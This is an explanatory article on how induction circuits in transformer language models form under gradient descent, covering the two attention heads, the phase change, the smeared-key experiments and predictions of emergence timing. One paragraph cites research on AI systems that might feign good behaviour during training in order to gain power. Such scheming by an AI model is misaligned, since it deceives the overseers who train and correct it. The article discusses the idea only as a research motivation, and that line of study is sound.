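# How induction heads form: gradient descent and circuit parts that work only together

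## Background: transformers, gradient descent and the puzzle of parts that need each other

An induction circuit is a mechanism inside transformer language models, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It continues patterns from earlier in the same text. For example, if an unusual name has occurred once and its first syllable appears again, the circuit raises the probability of the second syllable. The circuit needs at least two components, in different layers of the network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tracked 34 transformers through training for their 2022 paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Every model with more than one layer formed induction circuits early in training, over a short period.

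That regularity is odd, because neither component seems to improve the network's predictions much without the other. Gradient descent, the method that trains these networks, makes only small changes that immediately improve the predictions. Understanding how serious this difficulty is requires a rough idea of how such a network learns and how it is built.

### What a language model learns from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda, 2022), the surname Dursley splits into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary in the Anthropic experiments had 65,536 tokens.

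*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates the procedure with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The network first gives "all" a raw score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

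The training text needs no labels, because the word that comes next is the correct answer. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss at a single position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats, if "all" comes next, and about 2.5 nats if "that" comes next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have zero loss, while one that spread its probability evenly over 65,536 tokens would have a loss of about 11.1 nats. Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling the probability of the right token always lowers it by about 0.69 nats.

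### Gradient descent

What a network computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large model has billions. They start at random values. For each weight, the training program calculates the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one weight grew slightly and all the others stayed put. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way downhill:

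new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step. After each step, the program recalculates the slopes on new text, repeating the process for thousands or millions of steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of how such a simple rule can produce intelligence.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the four scores in the textbook example are themselves the weights and "all" is the correct word. The slope for the score of "all" is its probability minus one, or −0.56, and the slope for each other word's score is that word's probability. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises the score of "all" from 1.2 to 1.48 and slightly lowers the other three. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.54, and the loss falls from 0.82 to 0.61 nats. Real learning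 rates are far smaller. Real training also estimates each gradient from a limited batch of text, which adds random error to the steps, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

In this example, each of the four changes would have helped without the other three, but that is not guaranteed in general. The gradient describes the loss only very near the current weights, so a much better setting farther away has no effect on it unless the loss already slopes in that direction. Each slope is also calculated with the other weights held at their current values. If a component is useful only with a second one that does not exist yet, the slope for building the first can be zero.

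To find out when a mechanism appears, researchers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, during training and examine them afterwards. Olsson and colleagues kept 200 checkpoints for each of their small models, one every 50 steps. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that checkpoints provide only correlational evidence. If two things appear in the same checkpoint, one may or may not have caused the other.

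### Inside a transformer

A transformer processes all the positions in a text side by side. At each position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token there (and, in some designs, where the token stands). The network then applies a series of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and in a standard layer it changes as follows:

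stream after the layer = stream before + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Much work on induction circuits leaves out the MLPs because two layers of attention are enough for the circuit, and a model with only attention is far easier to analyse.

Since layers only add to the stream, its content at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing, but whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them erases it. The channel is wide, with 768 numbers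 per position in Anthropic's small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head often works with just 64 or 128, so different heads can use different parts of the stream without disturbing one another. Two components in different layers can therefore come to work together without special wiring, because the later one only has to learn to read what the earlier one writes.

An attention head is the unit that carries information from one position to another. Every layer has several, twelve in the small Anthropic models, and they operate in parallel. Each head has four sets of weights, for queries, keys, values and output, and at a given position it works in this order:

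1. The head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. Loosely, the query specifies what to look for and the key specifies what a position offers for matching.
2. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and sums the products. The result, up to a fixed scaling, is a score for that position: the better the match, the higher the score.
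3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The head also computes a value from the vector at each of these positions, the content it can pass on. It averages the values according to the attention weights, and the output weights translate the average into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the current position.

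A head has two separate things to learn. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and output determine what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that the two are independent. A head could attend to the right place and pass on nothing useful, or copy faithfully from the wrong place. An induction circuit has two heads, so more than two things have to go right for it to work.

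A trained transformer can also use information that was never in its training data. If a novel introduces a character with an invented name, by the tenth page a good model predicts that name well from the earlier pages. This is in-context learning, in which a model predicts better by using information in the current text, without any change to its weights. Muşat and colleagues contrast it with in-weights learning, in which training stores an association in the weights.

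Researchers measure in-context learning in different ways. One is to put a few worked examples of a task into the text, such as English words with their French translations, and see whether the model continues correctly. Olsson and colleagues mostly use a broader measure, which is how much the loss falls between an early and a late position in a long text. The controlled experiments of Singh and colleagues are closer to the first kind. The network sees two images with arbitrary labels, then another image from one of the two classes, and has to produce the matching label.

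### The puzzle

An induction circuit performs in-context learning in a very plain form. In the usual version, a previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each position with the identity of the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time. (Usage varies. Muşat and colleagues call the pair of heads an induction head; Singh and colleagues keep that name for the later head and call the whole an induction circuit, which causes less confusion.)

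Networks plainly learn circuits with interacting parts, although a simple argument suggests that they shouldn't. The induction head searches for marks that the previous-token head leaves in the residual stream, and without the induction head those marks go unused. Nanda draws the naive conclusion that a network with neither head should have no gradient towards forming either, so gradient descent should never discover the circuit. By that reasoning, training would produce only mechanisms like the four scores above, in which every weight contributes separately. Some step in the argument must be wrong, most likely the premise that each head is useless alone. Researchers often assume this without measuring it, and Singh and colleagues qualify it with "presumably".

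The answer matters to AI safety researchers because some of them doubt that training could assemble a goal-directed reasoner piece by piece. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power, raises the difficulty that SGD would have to build such a reasoner through tiny changes that each increase reward, which would be harder still if it required a lot of new reasoning machinery. The induction circuit is much simpler, but it has interdependent parts, and researchers can examine all of it throughout training.

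### Slope, flat region, barrier

"The parts only work together" can describe quite different situations. Suppose a mechanism of two parts lowers the loss by 0.40 nats when complete. The table gives invented figures for how each part alone might change the loss.

| Situation | First part alone | Second part alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.40 |
| Flat region | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
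| Barrier | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.40 |

In all three rows the parts are co-dependent, meaning that together they lower the loss far more than the sum of what each achieves alone. The rows differ only in how likely gradient descent is to learn the parts.

On a slope, each part reduces the loss a little by itself, which is enough for gradient descent to start building it. Once one part exists, the other reduces the loss much more, so its slope steepens. Nanda compares this with the usual account of how the eye evolved. A light-sensitive membrane was somewhat useful even without a lens, and its presence allowed the lens to develop later. However, the table shows only the effect of a finished part. Gradient descent needs the first small fraction of a part to help too, and a part that is useful when complete can be useless when one per cent built.

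Gradient descent has no such start in a flat region. If both parts are entirely absent, adding a trace of either leaves the loss unchanged, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent stays where it is. But an exact zero is a special case. Random starting weights contain faint traces of many possible parts, and a trace of one part gives the other a slight slope. The practical question is then how long gradient descent takes to escape (the mathematics comes later). A flat region shows up in training as a plateau, a period when the loss hardly falls. The small transformers of Singh and colleagues go through one. For a while they have learned only that the answer is one of the two labels shown, so their accuracy is 50 per cent and their loss is 0.69 nats. Then the loss drops abruptly almost to zero. Singh and colleagues suggest that the plateau may indicate a saddle point, where the gradient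 is zero but some direction still leads downhill.

A loss barrier is the worst of the three, because the loss has to rise before it can fall, and gradient descent pushes each part back as soon as it begins to form. One possible cause is a penalty on large weights, which many training set-ups include. A half-built part adds to the penalty without improving the predictions. A reader of Nanda's post raised this objection about a network that learns modular addition, where a general method has to develop from a weak start while memorised answers already work. Nanda replied that the measurements showed the general method strengthening smoothly, and guessed that the memorised part was shrinking at the same time, but had not checked this closely. Another possible cause is that a part has to give up an earlier function. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, first-layer heads contributed directly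 to the predictions early in training but not at the end, so a head may have to stop doing something useful before it can take on a new function. Still, a network has very many weights, and a rise in one direction blocks training only if there is no way around it. The random error in SGD can also carry the weights over a low barrier.

Which row of the table fits the induction circuit depends partly on the training text. In ordinary English, the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone, so a head that fetches the previous token could lower the loss from the start. Nanda also trained a two-layer transformer on random tokens in which the only regularity was a single repeated stretch, and the induction circuit still formed. In that text, the previous token carries no information about the next one, so a previous-token head cannot lower the loss until another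 part of the model uses its output.

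## How the two heads complete a repeated pattern

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole circuit with the five-token sequence "a b c a b", where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The likely continuation is c, because c followed b last time. To predict it, the model has to find the earlier b, move one step forward and copy the token there.

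### Position by position

The previous-token head works on all positions at once and leaves the following marks in the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | no usable mark |
| 2 | b | "after a" |
| 3 | c | "after b" |
| 4 | a | "after c" |
| 5 | b | "after a" |

Since heads only add to the stream, position 3 now carries the sum of two vectors, one for c and one for "after b".

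In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 turns the token there, b, into a query that matches the mark "after b". Each position's key comes from its mark, and only position 3 has that mark. If position 3 scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, softmax gives position 3 about 97 per cent of the attention. The head then takes the value at position 3, which encodes the token c, and writes it into the residual stream at position 5, where it raises the score of c as the next token. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model would otherwise score them equally. If the head adds 3 to the score of c, the probability of c rises from 0.25 to 0.87, and the loss at that position falls from 1.39 to 0.14 nats.

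The same thing happens one step earlier. The query from the a at position 4 matches the mark at position 2, and the head correctly predicts b. The tokens at the first three positions have no earlier copies. In that situation, induction heads typically attend to the first token of the text and copy little from it.

The longer the text, the higher a match must score to get most of the attention. If there are 2,048 positions and all the others score 0, a match that scores 5 gets only 7 per cent of the attention, and one that scores 12 gets 99 per cent. When Fittschen and colleagues built an induction circuit by hand, they set the average score of a match to 12.

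### The five computations

Singh and colleagues divide this process into five computations. The first two make up the previous-token head and the other three the induction head.

| Computation | In "a b c a b" | Result if it alone is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | From position 3, the first head attends to position 2 | The mark records the wrong token, or a blend of several |
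| Copy it | The first head writes "after b" at position 3 | Position 3 has no mark to match |
| Route queries, keys and values | The second head builds its query from the token b, its key from the mark "after b" and its value from the token c | The head matches or copies the wrong thing |
| Match | The query for b scores highly against "after b" | Attention spreads over many positions |
| Copy to the output | The value for c raises the score of c | The head attends to the right place, but the prediction does not improve |

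Position 3 holds the sum of two vectors, one for the token c and one marking that the previous token was b. The induction head must use only the mark to determine where to attend, and copy only the token. If its keys came from the tokens instead of the marks, the head at position 5 would attend to the earlier b at position 2 and predict b again. If both its keys and its values came from the marks, it would correctly attend to position 3 but still copy b.

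### Composition between heads

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. In the standard induction circuit this happens through the keys, so Olsson and colleagues call it K-composition. In symbols, let e(t) be the vector for token t, and let M be the value and output weights of the previous-token head combined into one matrix. After that head has acted, the stream at position j contains e(tⱼ) + M e(tⱼ₋₁). With W_Q and W_K for the query and key weights of the induction head, the part of the attention score that does the work is

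score(i, j) = [W_Q e(tᵢ)] · [W_K M e(tⱼ₋₁)]

The score compares the current token with the token before position j. It should be large when the two are the same and small otherwise. The two heads depend on each other in this formula. The induction head's key contains M, the weights of the previous-token head, so the whole term is zero if any of M, W_Q or W_K is zero.

Heads can also compose through the queries. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second kind of induction circuit that works this way. On "a b c a b", a head in an earlier layer would attend from position 5 to the previous b and bring back its position, 2. The induction head would then add one and attend to position 3. This circuit needs position information in the residual stream, and many designs don't put it there. Heads can also compose through the values, where a later head passes on content that an earlier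 head has already moved. Singh and colleagues found a noticeable amount of this in their networks.

The previous-token head looks like the simple half of the circuit, but attending one position back takes some machinery too. Fittschen and colleagues took it apart in a 12-layer model with 127 million weights. The model uses rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position, some pairs fast and some slowly. If the queries and keys are otherwise identical everywhere, the score depends only on the distance Δ between two positions:

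score(Δ) = Σ A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p)

Here θ_p is the angle pair p rotates per position, A_p is the pair's strength, and φ_p is the fixed angle by which the key leads the query. When φ_p equals θ_p for every pair, all the cosines peak at a distance of 1. In the trained model, this peak comes mostly from the fast-rotating pairs. Without them, one head's average attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

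For this to work, the previous-token head needs a vector that is the same at every position, and the MLP in the first layer supplies it. Setting that MLP's output to zero cut the head's previous-token attention to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average, which keeps only the constant part, left the head working perfectly. In this model, then, the previous-token head depends on the MLP, so the circuit has more parts than the two heads.

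### Recognising an induction head

Researchers usually find induction heads by their behaviour on random text, and the standard test is the prefix-matching score. Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and record each head's average attention to the token that followed the current token in an earlier repeat. (Their written definition reverses the order of the tokens in places, but they also say that the head attends to the token induction would predict next.) Using random tokens rules out heads that simply attend to plausible next words. On "a b c a b", the score would average the attention from position 4 to position 2 and from position 5 to position 3.

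A perfect head scores 1. Fittschen and colleagues use 128 random tokens repeated once, for which chance is about 0.008, and count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights, score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. No natural boundary separates induction heads from other heads, so any threshold is a convention.

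The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, not what it copies. Olsson and colleagues' formal definition therefore also requires the head to raise the model's output score for the token it attends to. They measure this copying on a scale from −1 to 1. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which helped to translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the translation head's output further.

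Interventions give better evidence than high scores alone that a head works as described above. When Fittschen and colleagues silenced the two previous-token heads that supplied most of one induction head's key, that head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.01. They also wrote the circuit by hand into a network with random weights, using statistics measured on the trained model but none of its weights. Before any training, the hand-built induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. The mechanism is thus sufficient to produce the behaviour, at least with the first-layer components that support it.

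A replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper tested how much of each head's usefulness the simple description captures. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on two-layer transformers without MLPs, which often had one head of each kind. The Redwood researchers removed a head and measured how much the loss rose, then restored it with an idealised attention pattern and measured how much of that rise disappeared. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference. For the induction head, an approximation that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent. If removing the induction head raised the loss by 0.20 nats, restoring it with the idealised pattern would leave the loss about 0.07 nats above its original level.

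So the textbook account is almost complete for the previous-token head, but it leaves out about a third of what the induction head contributes. Extending the approximation to longer matches, where the last two tokens had occurred together before, recovered a further 10 per cent. The head also copied some tokens loosely, favouring tokens with similar meanings. Larger models have more specialised induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy whole words, however many tokens long. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

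### Why one attention layer is not enough

A single-layer transformer can contain a previous-token head and a copying head, but they operate in parallel, so neither can use the other's output. Olsson and colleagues explain that this rules out the induction mechanism, because an induction head's score for a pair of positions must depend on a third token, the one before the position it attends to. An ordinary head computes its score from only the tokens at the two positions and possibly their locations.

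The texts "a b c a b" and "b a c a b" both end in b and have c in third place. In the first, the head should attend to c, because c follows the earlier b. In the second, it should attend to the a in second place, for the same reason. But in a one-layer model, the attention score from the final b to c is the same in both texts, because the key at position 3 doesn't depend on the tokens before it. A one-layer model can form induction heads if its designers mix the previous position's key into each key, as in an experiment that the next section describes.

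This argument leaves open whether a large enough single layer could solve the task in some roundabout way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large it would have to be. For a text of n tokens, the number of heads h, the width m of their vectors and the number of bits p per number must satisfy

h × m × p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

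for some constant C. The size of the layer must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof uses the network to send a message from Alice to Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob knows the position of the bit he wants. Alice does not know the position, so any single message that always lets Bob recover his bit must contain at least k bits. They write a text together in which Bob puts a "?" before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another "?". If the bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The token after the first "?" is 0, the bit Bob wants, so a network that performs induction gives the right answer.

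In a one-layer network, the final position takes a weighted average of values from the whole text. Alice can compute her share of that average without knowing where Bob put his "?", because her keys and values depend only on her own tokens and their positions. For each head she sends one averaged vector and one total weight, and Bob adds his share. This message must carry k bits, but its length depends on the size of the network, not on k, so the network must be large. This argument fails for a two-layer network, because a previous-token head in the first layer could write Bob's "?" into the position of the bit that follows it, and Alice could then no longer compute her second-layer keys alone.

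A two-layer transformer can be far smaller. Sanford and colleagues point to a construction with one head in each layer. The heads' width stays fixed, and only the precision grows, in proportion to the logarithm of n. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the circuit must match any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of one.

However, the lower bound barely constrains language models of ordinary size. For one layer of the small Anthropic models, with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16 bits per number, the product is about 147,000, well above their maximum text length of 8,192 tokens, so the theorem does not exclude a solution in a layer that size. Such a solution would have to fit information about the whole text into the heads' averages, and gradient descent would have to find it. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments on artificial data in which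 one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not.

### What each part is worth alone

The claim that neither head helps without the other is exact in the labelling task of Singh and colleagues, where the model sees a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A" and must answer 0. Memorising the labels is useless because each sequence assigns them at random from five possibilities. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head marks the label 0 as "after A", and the induction head matches that mark against the final A and sends the 0 to the output.

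The table groups the five computations into three parts. The previous-token head attends to the previous token and copies its information, the matching step routes and compares queries and keys, and the copying step routes the values and sends them to the output. The losses are calculated on the assumption that each part is either perfect or absent.

| Previous-token head | Matching step | Copying step | Prediction | Loss (nats) |
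|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | all five labels equally likely | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| yes | yes | no | all five labels equally likely | 1.61 |
| no | no | yes | the two labels in the text equally likely | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| yes | no | yes | the two labels in the text equally likely | 0.69 |
| no | yes | yes | the two labels in the text equally likely | 0.69 |
| yes | yes | yes | the correct label | near 0 |

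The copying step helps by itself. A head that attends evenly to the whole text and copies the labels it finds raises the scores of 0 and 1 equally, which excludes the other three labels and lowers the loss by 0.92 nats. The even split matters, because a network that picked one of the two labels at random and gave it a probability of 99 per cent would have an average loss of about 2.3 nats, worse than guessing evenly among all five. The networks trained by Singh and colleagues tended to weight the two labels equally during their plateau.

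Once copying works, the other two parts lower the loss only when both are present. Adding only the previous-token head leaves the loss at 0.69 nats, because no later head uses its marks. Adding only the matching step also leaves it at 0.69, because without those marks every position gets the same score and attention stays even. Adding both removes almost all of the remaining loss. This is the flat region from the earlier comparison of slope, flat region and barrier.

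Gradient descent can achieve the first drop in loss by improving the copying step alone, so the naive argument against induction circuits is wrong about that drop. The argument is stronger for the second drop, from 0.69 to nearly zero, although random starting weights already contain traces of both parts of the circuit.

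## The phase change as measured in language models

The induction circuit forms abruptly in ordinary language models, as it does in networks trained on a labelling task with random labels. One might expect more gradual improvement on ordinary text, which rewards learning thousands of other regularities at the same time, while the labelling task leaves a network little else to learn. Olsson and colleagues use the term "phase change", by analogy with melting ice, for the short stretch of training in which the circuit forms and in-context learning rises sharply.

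The 34 models include small ones with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion weights. Each model had only one training run, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same texts in the same order, which makes their similar timing less surprising. However, some of the small models were trained on a different dataset of only books and went through the same change.

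### The in-context learning score and the loss bump

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. The gap widened to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A typical model at first assigned the correct token at most 16 per cent more probability at position 500 than at position 50, and afterwards about 49 per cent more (e^0.4 is about 1.49).

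The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window of training. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The 50th and 500th tokens are arbitrary choices, but they don't produce the effect. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, whereas once the change had happened, it kept falling well beyond that point.

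The change is also visible in the ordinary loss curve, which normally flattens steadily. In models with more than one layer, the loss briefly fell faster than it had just before. Olsson and colleagues call this the bump, although the average loss never rises. The curve therefore gives no sign of a loss barrier, but improvements elsewhere could hide a small one. The bump is a large effect for a single mechanism, because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens and a skill such as arithmetic would barely show up in it.

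Some individual predictions got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier appearances of the name. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction circuit would predict "Dursley" again.

Oddly, the score after the phase change is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and after that both models improve by about the same amount. The mechanisms behind the score may still differ between the models, since a further 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain from a lower starting loss.

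In the small models, the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Each update used about a million tokens, so the change took some 2,000 updates, and about 40 snapshots fall within it. That is abrupt compared with the whole of training, but gradient descent still had thousands of small steps to build the circuit. The evidence is much coarser for the larger models, whose snapshots were saved at doubling intervals. For those with up to 810 million weights, only one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, lies between 2.5 and 5 billion.

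A scheduled change in the training settings could also produce a bump. In the small models, the penalty on large weights fell only at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change. But the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, and this rise overlapped with the phase change. The best evidence that the schedule did not set the timing is that some models with the same schedule went through the phase change earlier.

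### The smeared-key experiment

These models had a modified attention mechanism that Olsson and colleagues call smeared keys. Instead of relying on an earlier head for information about the previous token, they mix each position's key with the key of the position before:

new keyⱼ = σ(α) × keyⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × keyⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own number α, trained along with its other weights. The function σ(α) = 1 / (1 + e^−α) converts α into a mixing proportion between 0 and 1. The first position keeps its ordinary key because nothing precedes it.

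Take the sequence "a b c a b" again, and suppose the query for b scores 10 against the key for b and 0 against every other key. Without smearing, the final b would attend to the earlier b and to itself. If σ(α) is 0.1, the smeared key at position 3 is one tenth the key for c and nine tenths the key for b, so it scores 9. The two positions that hold b score 1 each, and the other two score 0, so softmax gives position 3 more than 99 per cent of the attention. The values are not smeared, so the head copies c, the correct continuation, without help from a head in an earlier layer.

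If induction heads cause the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper models with smeared keys might go through it earlier. The one-layer models did go through it, acquiring in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and the deeper models did so sooner than their standard counterparts. The detailed results cover only one- and two-layer models.

The result for one-layer models confirms that they are normally limited by the lack of previous-token information in their keys, not by depth as such. The earlier change in two-layer models is more relevant to how parts that work only together can form. It suggests that a standard model spends part of the time before the phase change building the previous-token step. With smeared keys, the model needs to learn very little for that step. Because σ(α) never quite reaches 1, every key contains at least a trace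 of the previous token from the first update, so the matching weights can start to improve before another head supplies that information.

But smearing changes every head in the model, and some heads may use it for purposes other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. Larger models may also have other mechanisms for it.

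### Where the evidence is causal

Researchers have directly observed induction heads forming during the phase change. Support for the further claim that these heads cause the rise in in-context learning depends on the type of model. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows.

| Models | Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Induction heads cause most of it |
|---|---|---|
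| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mostly from ablations, in which the researchers remove a head's output and measure the loss again. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, one head at a time, on snapshots from throughout training. In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For most other heads, removal raised the in-context learning score, probably because a damaged model predicts worse from general knowledge of the language, which leaves more for the context to contribute.

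These ablations provide little evidence about the previous-token head, whose main role in the circuit is to influence where later heads attend. The published ablations remove a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but preserve its influence on where those heads attend.

In models with MLPs, in-context learning can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs, which makes the effect of removing one head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the large models because of the cost. Their main alternative explanation is that, at the phase change, a model might learn more generally how to make its layers work together, which would produce induction heads and other multi-head mechanisms at once. Large models have more heads available for such mechanisms.

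In a later experiment, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026, *Mechanistic Data Attribution*) studied four open language models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million weights. They identified the training texts that most strengthened a chosen induction head, then retrained the models with those texts either removed or repeated. Removing them delayed the head's formation and weakened in-context learning, while repeating them strengthened both the head and in-context learning. This extends the causal evidence to the training of models with MLPs, but not conclusively, because the texts were highly repetitive and removing them may have weakened other mechanisms that benefit from repetition. The researchers also say that hidden common causes remain possible.

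### Predicting when the circuit forms

Published estimates of when induction heads form range from 64 million to 3 billion training tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) offer a simple explanation for much of this spread in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on web text, varying the number of texts per update (the batch size, B) and the number of tokens per text (the context size, C). Including six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they had 35 models in which induction heads formed.

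For each model they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and approximated its curve by three straight segments: a flat start, a steep rise and a final levelling off. The first corner marks the point of emergence. The best fit was

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, B^0.37 is 2.79 and C^0.62 is 73.5, so the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Each update processes 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, for a total of about 46 million. Three training runs with these settings, which differed only in their random seeds, averaged about 3,200 updates.

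The table sets the formula's predictions beside the averages for all six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated in this way.

| Texts per update | Tokens per text | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
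| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

With a larger batch, the circuit forms after fewer updates but more tokens. By the formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23 per cent and raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the circuit still takes many successive updates to form. Going from 128 to 512 texts per batch quadrupled the data per update but saved only about 160 updates.

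Across all 35 models, predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at r = .986. This correlation somewhat overstates the formula's predictive power, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which are known in advance. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation.

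Between 50 million and 7 billion weights, model size had no detectable effect on when the circuit formed (p = .966). Larger models would be expected to form it sooner if they simply had a better chance of starting with a lucky combination of heads. The smallest models may be an exception. Chen and colleagues found that the Pythia model with 14 million weights formed its main induction head between updates 1,000 and 2,000, while the one with 160 million had done so by about update 800, with the same batch and context size. However, they counted a head as formed only once its score was fairly high, not when the score began to rise.

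The numerator is not a universal constant either. The small Anthropic models were trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, with about a million tokens, or roughly 128 texts, per update. The formula predicts a phase change after about 360 updates, or less than 0.4 billion tokens, but it came at 1 to 3 billion. The models' learning rate was still rising at the predicted point, which probably explains part of the delay. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and a short warm-up for all the models they trained, so their formula has no term for either. They also expect vocabulary size to matter.

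### How much repetition the text must contain

With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, the circuit did not form within a billion tokens of training. More than 95 per cent of such texts contain no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would rarely be useful. The limit comes from the text rather than the network. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum, a student at the University of Amsterdam, reported that models easily learned induction from artificial texts only four tokens long.

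Longer texts contain more repetition, but they also supply more tokens per update. To separate the two effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context size fixed and selected texts so as to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. (In artificial recall tasks, longer texts can delay learning, because the right token is harder to find among more distractors.)

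They then measured repetition more precisely with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the final F, so the reliability is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

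Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and trained 60 models with different combinations of the two quantities. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that did not was approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

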